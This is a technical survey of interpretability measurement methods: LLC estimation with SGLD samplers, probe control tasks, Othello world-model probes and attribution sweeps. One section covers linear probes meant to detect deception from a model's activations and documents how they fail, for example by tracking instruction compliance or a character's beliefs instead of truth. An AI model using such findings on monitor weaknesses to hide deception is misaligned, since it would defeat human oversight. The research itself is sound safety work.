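All five samplers had an average relative error near zero at some step size. For plain SGLD, however, a significant fraction of runs diverged at those step sizes and returned no estimate, so its apparent lack of bias there depends on excluding those runs from the average. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less. Their advantage was smaller at 100 million parameters than at 10 million, and less clear at 100,000.

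The ranking was different on the smallest networks, where SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD consistently overestimated the LLC at the less degenerate solutions, for reasons Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain. Plain SGLD was accurate at those solutions but underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate ones. Because this error depends on degeneracy, it does not cancel in a comparison of two stages of training. If a network moved from a less degenerate solution to a more degenerate one, SGLD would exaggerate the drop in its LLC.

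Hitchcock and Hoogland also computed an order preservation rate, the share of pairs of networks that the estimates ranked correctly. Guessing would give 50%. For the larger models, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD preserved the order over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers, including some step sizes too small to give accurate values. This is consistent with small steps making every estimate too low by a similar proportion.

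The ordering test is fairly easy, though. Layer widths in the 10-million class ranged from 500 to 2,000. By Aoyagi's formula, the LLC grows roughly with the square of the width when the other proportions stay the same, so the true values can differ by a factor of 16. Neighbouring checkpoints of one training run are usually much closer together, so a sampler that orders the benchmark networks well could still put the checkpoints in the wrong order.

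### Wrong answers that look right

When the step size is too large, RMSPropSGLD's loss trace (the loss at each step) shows large spikes, and its estimates exceed the theoretical maximum of half the parameter count by orders of magnitude. AdamSGLD gets worse gradually, with no obvious sign of a problem in its loss traces. Hitchcock and Hoogland count RMSPropSGLD's abrupt failure as an advantage. This seems right, because a researcher who sees an impossible number can reduce the step size and rerun the estimate, but may publish a wrong number that looks plausible.

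The same difference appeared in a small language model, a four-layer attention-only transformer for which no exact LLC exists. RMSPropSGLD gave consistent curves across step sizes for the LLC of single attention heads over training. It returned no number when the step was too large, while SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values. Consistency is the best available evidence when the exact answer is unknown, but it is weaker than accuracy because a sampler can be consistently wrong.

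*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* reports a step-size sweep that includes a misleading success. The loss is *u*²*v*², whose LLC is exactly 0.5. The first estimate uses the mean of the loss, and the second uses its variance. With the study's temperature and localization, a perfect sampler would return 0.43 for the first and 0.42 for the second. The table gives averages over five runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

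| Scaled step size | Estimate from mean loss | Estimate from variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 3.31 ± 0.80 | 4.06 ± 2.92 |
| 0.001 | 0.30 ± 0.25 | 0.23 ± 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 ± 0.04 | 0.43 ± 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 ± 0.12 | 3.07 ± 4.90 |
| 1 | 0.57 ± 0.14 | 9.45 ± 17.14 |

The mean-loss estimate comes closest to the true LLC of 0.5 at a step size of 0.5, because the upward error from the large step happens to offset the downward error from the finite temperature. The variance shows that the chain is badly unstable there. A researcher who knows the true LLC can therefore still choose the wrong setting by comparing the estimate with this theoretical limit instead of the value that a perfect sampler would give under the same conditions.

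A stable chain can also move away from the minimum it is being used to measure. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies a small network that packs several features into two dimensions. Its solutions fall into distinct arrangements, or phases, and a badly chosen step size can let the chain drop from one phase into another. If the loss is 0.01 lower in the second phase and the chain spends half its time there, the estimate at *n*β = 1,000 falls by about 5, even if both phases have the same LLC.

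### A formula tested by its slope

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* studies grokking, a jump in test accuracy that comes long after a network has memorised its training data. It derives exact LLCs for a nonlinear network that learns to add two numbers modulo a prime *p* and has *K* hidden neurons that square their inputs. If the final solution has no special algebraic structure, its LLC is *K*(3*p* − 1)/2, which is 80,896 for *p* = 53 and *K* = 1,024.

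The researchers tested whether the final estimates rose linearly with *p* and with *K*, and they did. This is a weaker test than the one with deep linear networks, because a sampler that always returned 40% of the true value would also produce straight lines.

The absolute values matter because the study explains grokking as a move during training from a memorising solution with a high LLC to a generalising one with a lower LLC. For the same network, the study's formula for memorising solutions gives at most *pK*/2, or 27,136, which is well below the 80,896 for the generalising solution. This does not refute the explanation, because the memorising formula treats the first layer's weights as frozen and so ignores their directions, and the study allows for a trained network that effectively uses fewer than *K* distinct neurons. If the smaller number of neurons were the whole reason, the generalising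 network would have to use no more than 343 of its 1,024 neurons, and a straight line on a graph cannot show whether it does.

### Pythia-1B without a known answer

Ji and colleagues examined what SGLD does in Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters. They ran it on five of the model's components and on the whole model at four points in training, with two chains for each of the 24 conditions. The loss was the model's error in predicting closing brackets. The model counted as nearly unchanged only if, among other limits, its accuracy moved by at most two percentage points and no weight matrix moved by more than half its typical size.

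Every chain left this region under the reference software's standard settings, mainly because of random noise. At a step size of 0.00001, the noise alone moved each weight by about 0.04 in 160 steps, and the median displacement was three times the typical size of a weight. The estimates were negative in 21 to 24 of the 24 conditions, with medians of −172 at *n*β = 636 and −544 at *n*β = 1,700. They were negative because the sampler's gradient steps had fine-tuned the model on the bracket data, which lowered the loss along the chain below its starting value. A median of −172 corresponds to an average drop of 0.27 nats (the unit of log loss), which is substantial for a model with a final bracket loss of 1.38. At a step size of 0.0001, the chains for the whole model and for its MLP blocks diverged.

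The much lower *n*β of 1.77, which Ji and colleagues had used in a large sweep over training, caused the opposite problem. The gradient had almost no influence compared with the noise, and the whole model's loss at the end of training rose from 1.38 to 10.56. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,304 tokens would give a loss of 10.83, so the chain was mostly sampling models that predicted little better than chance.

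With γ at a million, all 48 chains stayed inside the region, but the draws followed only the localizing Gaussian, or prior. The localization formula implies that such an estimate mostly reflects total curvature. Ji and colleagues used a different sampler to stay near the trained weights, and their estimates for the 144 components had a rank correlation of 0.997 with total curvature.

Defenders of the standard estimator can fairly object to the choice of loss. The theory assumes that the model is at a minimum of the loss, but Pythia-1B learned from general text, so there is no reason to expect it to be at a minimum for a small set of bracket strings. On the model's own training data, the slope might be gentler and negative estimates rarer. Defenders could also argue, as Chen and Murfet do, that the estimator measures a coarser landscape and need not preserve every prediction. That might justify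 some movement away from the trained weights, but it hardly justifies moving so far that the model performs about as badly as guessing.

### Claims that need only relative values

Many published uses of the local learning coefficient (LLC) do not depend on its absolute size. Researchers plot the estimate over training and interpret a bend as the start of a new stage, or they compare attention heads within one model. A bias that multiplied every estimate by the same factor would not change these findings.

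Other claims require estimates with the right scale. In singular learning theory, Bayesian preference goes to the solution with the lower value of *n* × loss + λ log *n*, where *n* is the number of examples and λ is the LLC. A solution whose loss is 0.001 lower than another's and whose LLC is 100 higher becomes the preferred one at about 1.4 million examples. If the sampler returns half the true LLCs, the predicted switch comes at about 670,000. An error of that size can easily occur. In the large Pythia sweep, averaging over only the last 60 steps instead of the whole chain typically multiplied the estimates by 1.89.

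The same change barely affected the ranking of the components, with a median rank correlation of 0.994 between the two versions. Halving or doubling the localization radius or the inverse temperature also barely changed the ranking in a smaller set of 18 components measured with the more local sampler, with correlations of at least 0.975.

The units in which the sampler moves the weights had a larger effect. Ji and colleagues first scaled the movements to the typical size of each weight matrix. The rank correlation between the resulting estimates and the effect of removing each component was 0.64 on synthetic bracket strings and 0.16 on brackets in natural text. When they instead moved every weight by the same absolute amount, the correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56. The second version also changed the overall size of the movements, so it is not certain that the units caused the increase.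 Still, depending on the version used, a researcher could conclude that the LLC is a poor guide or a reasonable one to which components matter in natural text.

Stable relative values can also reflect the trained model's loss rather than its complexity. In the large sweep, the whole model's sampled loss was always close to the loss from guessing, so the estimate was roughly a constant minus the trained model's own loss. Across 154 checkpoints, the estimate had a correlation of 0.99 with the negative of that loss. The apparent rise in complexity as the model learned therefore largely reflected its falling loss. The pattern was weaker after the first 2,000 training steps.

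The curves for single components were more informative. Their median correlation with the model's ability to represent the distance to the last unmatched bracket was 0.75, and the relationship remained after controlling for the loss. But for changes between neighbouring checkpoints, the correlation was only 0.05. Noise from short chains could explain some of this weakness, but any claim that a stage began at a particular checkpoint depends on these changes.

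### The localization audit

Whether a curve rises or falls can also depend on the estimator. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance* trained five small networks to recognise handwritten digits and computed several statistics from the same chains. Two of them modify the standard estimate by replacing the checkpoint's own loss with a different reference loss. Another, the variance of the loss, needs no reference. In a direction where the loss is quadratic, (*n*β)² times this variance is 1/2, the same as the standard estimate. Evaluating the loss on small batches adds noise to the variance, so the study estimated this noise by repeated evaluation and subtracted it.

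| Statistic | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, checkpoint's own loss as reference | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Mean, lowest loss on the chain as reference | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| Mean, lowest loss on the final checkpoint's chain as reference | 4,323 | 503 | 91 |
| Variance, uncorrected | 3,084 | 801 | 559 |
| Variance, corrected for evaluation noise | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |

Between epochs 40 and 100, the standard estimate and the corrected variance rise while the other three fall. A researcher could therefore conclude from the same chains that the networks became either more or less complex late in training, depending on the estimate used.

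The large negative value at epoch 1 is a sign that the networks were still learning quickly. If the loss is linear with gradient *g*, the standard estimate is −(*n*β)²|*g*|²/γ, and the variance estimate is the same size but positive. Early in training, both estimates can therefore measure how fast the loss is falling instead of the complexity of a solution.

The audit then repeated the measurements at epochs 1, 40 and 100 with four localization radii, the largest eight times the smallest. The corrected variance fell between epochs 1 and 40 in all 20 combinations of network and radius, then rose by epoch 100 in 19 of them. The standard estimate rose between epochs 40 and 100 in all 20. These directions are robust to the choice of radius, but the sizes depend on it. The corrected variance at epoch 40 ranged from 65 at the smallest radius to 840 at the largest. For the uncorrected variance,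 even the direction depended on the radius, with an average change after epoch 40 of −346 at the smallest and +76 at the largest.

The meaning of the late rise is less clear. After the variation that a straight slope could explain was removed, the rise appeared in only 3 of the 20 combinations. The study therefore treats the corrected variance as a diagnostic that depends on the radius, not as a pure measure of curvature or an LLC.

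Differences between training runs also add uncertainty. The digit study used five runs, and the grokking study averaged its main curves over 100 random seeds. A bend in a single run's curve might be due to chance. Researchers can test this by training with new seeds. They can also measure how far the estimate drifts in runs where the supposed stage never occurs.

### Calibration and diagnostics

Several checks would have caught most of these failures. An LLC cannot be negative or exceed half the parameter count, so an estimate outside that range means the settings or the reference loss is wrong. A sweep over step sizes can find a plateau, but it cannot detect bias from localization. If the loss trace is still rising, the chain has not settled. In the large Pythia sweep, the average loss was higher in the second half of the retained steps than in the first in 90.5% of cases, so Ji and colleagues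 describe the results as responses to a finite run, not as LLCs.

Running several chains allows a further test using R-hat, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and approaches 1 when the chains agree. In a separate set of runs, Ji and colleagues used four chains and a sampler that can reject a proposed step, which removes the step-size error. They required an R-hat below 1.01 and the equivalent of at least 400 independent samples. Of 630 matched pairs of runs, 405 passed. The failures were concentrated at high inverse temperatures, which matters because the estimate approaches the true LLC only as the inverse temperature grows.

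Chains can also give similar estimates after all of them have left the region of interest. To rule this out, researchers need to measure how much the predictions have changed at the sampled weights. Ji and colleagues built this check into their main method by drawing small random displacements and keeping only those that preserved the predictions. They also replaced the bracket loss with the difference between the sampled model's predictions and the trained model's, which is zero at the trained weights and positive wherever the predictions differ. The trained model is then always at a minimum, and the estimate can never be negative. This solves the problem of the reference loss, but it means a negative estimate can no longer reveal that a chain has moved far away. Such a chain would instead return a large positive estimate that could be mistaken for high complexity.

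## Control experiments on probes

Samplers can be checked against exact answers on deep linear networks, but nobody knows in advance how much grammar a layer of a language model represents. Researchers therefore check probes with control experiments. They train the same probe on labels that the network cannot have learned, or on a network that has learned nothing, and compare its scores with the original ones.

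### Random labels for each word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied ELMo, a recurrent language model with two contextual layers. In one task, a probe assigned one of 45 parts of speech to each word. To build the matching *control task*, they gave every distinct word a random tag, drawn according to the real tags' frequencies. A word keeps its tag regardless of context, so if "run" draws "adjective", it counts as an adjective in every sentence. They trained probes of the same design and size on the real tags and on the random ones. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random tags.

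The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. A probe that can do this may also have memorised the real tags, because many words nearly always have the same part of speech.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
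| The same with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

These probes have almost the same accuracy on the real tags, but their selectivity varies by a factor of six. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to constrain a probe, but it did not make the multilayer probes more selective at this task. Shrinking the hidden layer made them more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. A suitable amount of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and training on fewer sentences also increased selectivity, but stopping training early had little effect.

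The results were less clear for a harder task, finding the word on which each word depends grammatically. For each distinct word, the control task attached every occurrence to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was negative. Training on fewer sentences now reduced accuracy considerably, and dropout raised the selectivity of the simplest probe from 6.6 to 16.7. A regularizer that works for one task may therefore not work for another.

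Hewitt and Liang also found that the two kinds of probe made different mistakes. The multilayer probe often labelled "Systems" in a company name as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe made this error less often. They suggest that the multilayer probe combined separate signs that the word was plural and that it was a name, a combination that ELMo itself may not represent.

Selectivity also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), as in earlier studies, but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). On an untrained network running on ELMo's word embeddings, accuracy was 96.3%, almost as high as on the second layer, but selectivity was only 20.6. For grammatical dependencies, the simplest probe was about equally selective on both layers, at 6.7 and 6.2.

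### What selectivity measures

Hewitt and Liang described control tasks as learnable only by the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this assumption on GPT-2 by replacing its trained weights with random ones. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, changing the weights should not have affected it. They compared two ordinary probes with a prompting method, which learns a prefix that makes the language model itself produce the tag.

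| Method | Trained GPT-2: real tags | Trained GPT-2: random tags | Random GPT-2: real tags | Random GPT-2: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Logistic regression | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |

Control accuracy fell for all three methods, so it depends on the representation as well as the probe. The two controls also support opposite conclusions about prompting. Prompting has the lowest selectivity on trained GPT-2, which suggests that it memorises the most. On random GPT-2, it barely beats the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns the least by itself. The second comparison is biased in prompting's favour, though, because prompting works through the model's own layers, so randomising them impairs the probe as well as the representation.

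A probe may score lower on random tags at ELMo's second layer simply because individual words are harder to recognise there, an explanation Hewitt and Liang offer themselves. This weakens any claim that the second layer represents parts of speech better than the first, and it leaves open which layer holds more grammatical information.

Selectivity is also hard to compare between tasks. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity throughout training for the length and depth of grammatical dependencies. These properties depend more on context than on the word, so labels fixed for each word were easier to decode than the real ones. Selectivity still rose steadily during training, so its trend was informative despite its uninformative sign. In tasks about short word sequences, selectivity was higher than the real probe's own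 score. The test sequences never appeared in the training set, so the control probe could not predict their labels and had a negative score, which raised selectivity when subtracted.

A control also has to match the shortcut that researchers want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested probes that separate successful from failed hidden states along a model's written reasoning. Success rates differed between positions, so a probe could score well by detecting only the position. One control gave every state at a position the same random label. A stricter one shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the stricter control, so position alone could not explain their scores.

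*Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model saw benchmark questions in training, requires two controls. One uses random labels, and the other is the best classifier that researchers can build from surface differences between the two sets of questions. Random labels alone would not reveal that a probe was detecting only a difference in writing style between the sets.

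### Untrained networks and description length

Researchers used untrained networks as a baseline for probes before they used control tasks. Zhang and Bowman (2018) found that an untrained recurrent network came within three percentage points of their best language model at tagging parts of speech (*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*). On a harder tagging task with 1,327 tags, it was eight points behind. When the probe had only 1% of its training data, the untrained network did worse than every trained model and worse than a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag.

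Zhang and Bowman suspected that probes on the untrained network were identifying neighbouring words and memorising which tags went with them. They tested this by training probes to name the neighbouring words, and the probes did better on the untrained network than on any trained one. Probes can memorise more of these pairings when they have more training data, so training the language model seems to add little grammatical information when probe data is plentiful and a lot when it is scarce.

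In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed directly measuring the effort of learning. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the network's activations, but only the sender has the labels. If a probe gives the correct label a probability *p*, sending that label takes log₂(1/*p*) bits. This is 5.5 bits when the probe gives 45 tags equal probability, and 0.04 bits when it gives the correct tag a probability of 97%.

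In the *online code*, the two sides start without a trained probe, and the sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed. Both sides train a probe on these labels and use it to encode the next batch, then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat. The description length is the total number of bits sent. If the probe can learn a task from few examples, the labels soon take fewer bits to send, whereas if it must memorise thousands of unrelated tags, they take many bits for longer. Voita and Titov's second method, the variational code, explicitly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and it gave similar results.

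Voita and Titov tested the online code on Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers. Layer 0 holds ELMo's word embeddings, which do not depend on context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real / random tags (%) | Description length: real / random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags take nearly twice as many bits to send. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten combinations of probe depth and width. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Changing the random seed also reversed the accuracy order of layers 1 and 2, from 97.48% and 97.31% with one seed to 97.38% and 97.48% with another. The description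 lengths of the two layers remained clearly different.

Description length therefore removes much of the sensitivity to probe size and seed, but it doesn't settle which layer is better. The first layer scores better on description length, while the second scores better on selectivity. Description length measures how easily a probe learns the tags by any route, including by recognising words, whereas selectivity penalises a layer for making words easy to recognise. The choice between them depends on what "better" is taken to mean. Description length also still depends on the type of probe and the learning algorithm, which sender and receiver must agree on beforehand, so it may not be as stable across very different probes as it was across ten similar ones.

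*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) adds a limit that neither remedy gives, the highest score a probe could reach. This *ceiling* is the score achievable from the full input, and the *floor* is the score achievable from a chosen set of simple inputs. The paper then expresses a probe's score as a share of the distance between the two.

Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several noisy studies and probed them for the total weight that the studies deserved. When the test data changed, the share of variance that the probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the range between the floor and the ceiling before the change and 82% after it, so its score fell because the data were less informative, not because the representation had deteriorated.

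### The Othello labels

A dispute about a model that plays the board game Othello centred on how researchers labelled the squares. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model learned to predict the next move from the names of the squares already played, such as A4, without being given the rules or shown a board. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before.

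Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, to test whether the model kept track of the board. Linear probes did poorly at every layer. Their lowest error was 20.4%, not much better than the 27% to 29% on a network with random weights. A probe with two layers of weights had an error of 1.7% on the trained model's seventh layer, against 26.2% on the random network. The high error on the random network shows that the larger probe could not reconstruct the board by itself. The researchers concluded that the model had developed a nonlinear representation of the board.

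Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same model with different labels in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it was, instead of black or white. The linear probe's accuracy rose from at most 75.0% to 99.6%, which was higher than the 98.7% that the larger probe reached with the colour labels.

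The labels matter so much because a disc's colour is the product of two variables, and a linear probe can add variables but not multiply them, just as it cannot tell whether two bits differ. Let *m* be +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let *t* be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour is then *m* × *t*, with +1 for black. A probe with a hidden layer can do this multiplication. About half the squares are empty over an average game, so a linear probe that recognised every empty square and guessed every colour would be right about 75% of the time, which is almost exactly what Nanda and colleagues measured.

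Li, Hopkins and colleagues were therefore right that the model represents the board, but the apparent nonlinearity came from their labels. Probe capacity mattered only because a larger probe could convert one labelling into the other. The usual controls test whether a successful probe is too powerful, so they could not have caught this mistake, where the misleading result was a weak probe's failure. When a linear probe fails, it shows only that the probe could not decode the chosen labels at the chosen layer.

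The random-network baseline also differed between the studies. Linear probes on a random network classified 71% to 73% of squares correctly in Li, Hopkins and colleagues' study, but only 34% to 37% in Nanda and colleagues' study. The latter baseline is probably a poor guide to what a probe can learn alone, because it is well below the 61.8% that Nanda and colleagues got by guessing each square's most common state at each move. The gap between 75.0% and 99.6% doesn't depend on this baseline.

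*MetaOthello* (2026) extended the finding to models that learn several variants of the game at once. Linear probes could still read "mine", "yours" and "empty", though less accurately than in models trained on a single variant.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tried to avoid the weaknesses of trained probes. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and looked for a linear mapping that aligned one model's internal representations with another's. After alignment, average similarity in the pairs they compared ranged from 69% to 97%. In the two best models, the square with the representation most similar to that of the top predicted move was next to it on the board. Yuan and Søgaard regard these results as much stronger evidence for a learned board than the earlier probe results.

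Their study broadens the evidence to more architectures, but the alignment compares models with one another rather than with the board. Two models could have similar representations because both encode the same list of moves. The aligned models had trained on only 20,000 games, and on the synthetic games they predicted illegal moves between 24% and 38% of the time, so high similarity evidently does not require an accurate representation of the board. The study did not retest the labels, so the evidence for the linear code still comes mainly from the probes.

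### Instruction pairs for deception probes

Safety researchers hope to use probes to detect deception from a model's activations. The labels usually come from a pair of instructions. In a common method, researchers tell the model to pretend to be an honest person in one prompt and a deceptive person in another. They then add the same factual statement as the model's reply to both prompts and train a linear probe to distinguish the two sets of activations.

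Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B with different combinations of settings. They then calculated how much of the variance in performance each setting explained, and repeated the analysis on the larger Llama 3.3 70B.

| Setting | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
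| Set of factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on the range of values tried. The study tried 57 instruction pairs, including some about behaviours such as joking, but the Gemma analysis covered only three layers. Testing every layer might have increased the layer's share. Still, the instruction pair dominated in both models, so researchers who tune the layer and keep a standard prompt are probably tuning the setting that matters less.

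The choice of instruction pair can reverse the result. Natarajan and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random deceptive response gets a higher score than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. On a set of questions where the model knows the facts but is pressured to lie, the standard pair gave an AUC of 0.374, so the probe usually rated honest responses as more deceptive than deceptive ones. A pair about lying under pressure gave 0.697. On a test with more explicit lying, the best alternative barely improved on the standard pair, with an AUC of 0.985 compared with 0.984.

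Across ten test sets, the standard pair had a mean AUC of 0.689. The best single replacement, chosen on separate validation examples, raised this to 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each test set gave 0.797, but this figure is inflated because the winners were picked after seeing the results. To check how much of the gain was luck, Natarajan and colleagues chose the best of 16 pairs on one half of each test set and ranked it on the other half. It came first again in 45% of cases, against about 6% by chance. Part of the gain is therefore real, though the choice was much less reliable on some test sets than on others.

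Natarajan and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that the probes detect the intent to deceive, and that different instructions pick out different kinds of intent. The probes may instead detect something else that the instructions change. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes for this possibility. All eight were linear and differed mainly in their training data.

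In one experiment, three models answered factual questions both as ordinary assistants and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. The instructions alone revealed which answers were false, so a probe could succeed by recognising the character. Many probes failed when this clue was removed by having the true and the false answers appear under the same character's instructions.

Three further tests reversed correlations that are common in training data. In one, the false answer followed a formatting instruction and the true answer broke it. In another, examples in the prompt made false answers more likely than true ones. The last gave the model a character who privately held a false belief. Every earlier probe failed at least one test, which suggests that many had learned to track compliance, likelihood or a character's beliefs instead of truth. A new probe trained on simple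 facts, with added examples of answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three. Better training data can therefore help, but the new probe could still depend on a correlation that nobody has tested.

### Whether the model uses the information

Control experiments can show that a probe did not learn its task by itself or rely on a particular shortcut. Because they leave the model's computation unchanged, they cannot show that the model uses the information the probe extracts. To test whether it does, researchers alter the activations and observe the model's behaviour.

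In the Othello model, Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted the activations until their probe reported a changed square, then checked whether the model's predictions suited the new board. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single vector at each layer. When they flipped a disc's colour this way, the predicted moves contained an average of 0.10 errors relative to the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. This is good evidence that the model uses the board to predict moves. Late in the game, however, the model often computed the right moves before the layer where the probe could read the whole board, so it may also have simpler ways of finding them.

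A model that uses information for one task may not use it for others. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) fine-tuned Othello models on small amounts of new data and examined how they extrapolated. The models played legal moves nearly 100% of the time but did not rely on the board when learning the new tasks.

Researchers often delete the direction in activation space that a linear probe has found. If the model's accuracy drops, they conclude that the model needed the information, and if accuracy doesn't change, they conclude that it didn't. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that both conclusions can be wrong because the information often remains in the activations after the deletion. Jiang used models that tracked simple quantities, such as whether a string contains an odd number of ones, and trained a new probe after deleting the direction. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy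 was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

Jiang explains this with two coordinates that hold the same bit, *h* = (*y*, *y*). If the first probe reads the first coordinate, deleting that coordinate leaves (0, *y*), and a new probe can read *y* from the second. A model that relies on the first coordinate will fail after the deletion, while one that relies on the second will be unaffected. Neither result shows whether the model can work without *y*.

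Jiang removed more of the information by deleting one direction after another, retraining the probe each time, until the probe did no better than chance or 100 directions had been deleted. On two of the tasks, deleting a single direction had reduced the models' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Deleting the whole set reduced it by between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 4%. Most of the models' performance therefore depended on information that had seemed irrelevant when only one direction was deleted.

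The number of directions deleted affects the result. On a task about nested brackets, deleting 32 random directions from a transformer with 128 dimensions removed 4% of its accuracy above chance, while deleting 100 removed 59%. A large drop after 100 deletions could therefore be mostly general damage. The choice of layer can matter too. Probes on a small Mamba network were perfect at more than one layer, so chance differences between training runs decided which layer counted as best. Deleting a direction lowered accuracy by 12% to 14% at one of these layers and had no effect at the other.

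In larger, pretrained networks with 130 to 160 million parameters, Jiang deleted up to 256 directions, but the probe fell to chance in only 4 of 16 cases. Even complete deletion would prevent only linear probes from reading the information. In one small Mamba run, the probe fell to chance after 23 deletions, yet the model performed its task as well as before.

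## Sweeps of one setting at a time in attribution methods

For most networks, nobody knows how much each part of an input contributed to an output, so researchers can't check an attribution method against the right answer. They can still test how much its scores depend on a setting by running the method at a reference value, changing only that setting, running it again on the same model and input, and measuring how similar the two explanations are.

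### Heatmaps under changed settings

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, varied one setting at a time in attribution methods for image classifiers. They used 1,735 photographs that all four of their networks classified correctly. Two of the networks were standard, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and the other two were "robust" versions trained to ignore small adversarial changes to the pixels.

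The seven methods tested each produce a heatmap with a score for every pixel. The plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients all use the output's sensitivity to each pixel. SmoothGrad averages this sensitivity over noisy copies of the image. The sliding-patch method covers one square at a time and records how far the predicted probability falls. LIME greys out random groups of neighbouring pixels, called superpixels, and estimates the effect of each group. Meaningful Perturbation searches for the smallest area that, when blurred, sharply lowers the predicted probability.

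| Method | Setting | Reference | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Noisy copies | 50 | 100, 200, 500, 800 |
| SmoothGrad | Standard deviation of the noise | 0.2 | 0.1, 0.3 |
| Sliding patch | Patch width in pixels | 29 | 5, 17, 41, 53 |
| LIME | Random seed | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| LIME | Masked images | 500 | 1,000 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | Blur radius | 10 | 5, 30 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | Optimisation steps | 300 | 10, 150, 450 |

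All of these settings changed the heatmaps, and patch width had a larger effect than the settings of SmoothGrad or Meaningful Perturbation. This is because the best width depends on the size of the object, which varies from photograph to photograph. In a test with pictures of a tennis ball 84 pixels wide, patches of up to 29 pixels gave blank heatmaps, because covering a small part of the ball hardly changed the prediction. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, large patches marked an area bigger than the ball.

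The number of noisy copies in SmoothGrad is a numerical setting because the average stabilizes as the number increases. Patch width is a definitional setting because it changes the effect being tested, from losing a detail with a small patch to losing a whole region with a large one.

Some settings also changed how the standard and robust networks compared. As the blur radius grew, heatmaps for the standard ResNet became noisier and more scattered, while those for the robust version became smoother and more compact. Meaningful Perturbation converged within about ten steps on the robust networks but took much longer on the standard ones. Stopping both searches early would therefore mean comparing a converged explanation for a robust network with an unconverged one for a standard network.

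### What dataset averages hide

Two heatmaps can differ in many pixels and still be equally accurate, so Bansal and colleagues also scored each heatmap in three ways. The localization error measures how badly the heatmap locates the main object. The deletion score measures how quickly the predicted probability falls as the highest-scoring pixels are set to zero, and the insertion score measures how quickly it rises as those pixels are added to a blank image.

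Changing a setting also changed these scores for a typical image. The standard deviation of the localization error across settings was about half the mean error on the standard networks and about a third on the robust ones. Changing the patch width from 53 pixels to 52 or 54 left the heatmaps almost identical, but the localization error on the standard networks still varied by about 10% of its mean.

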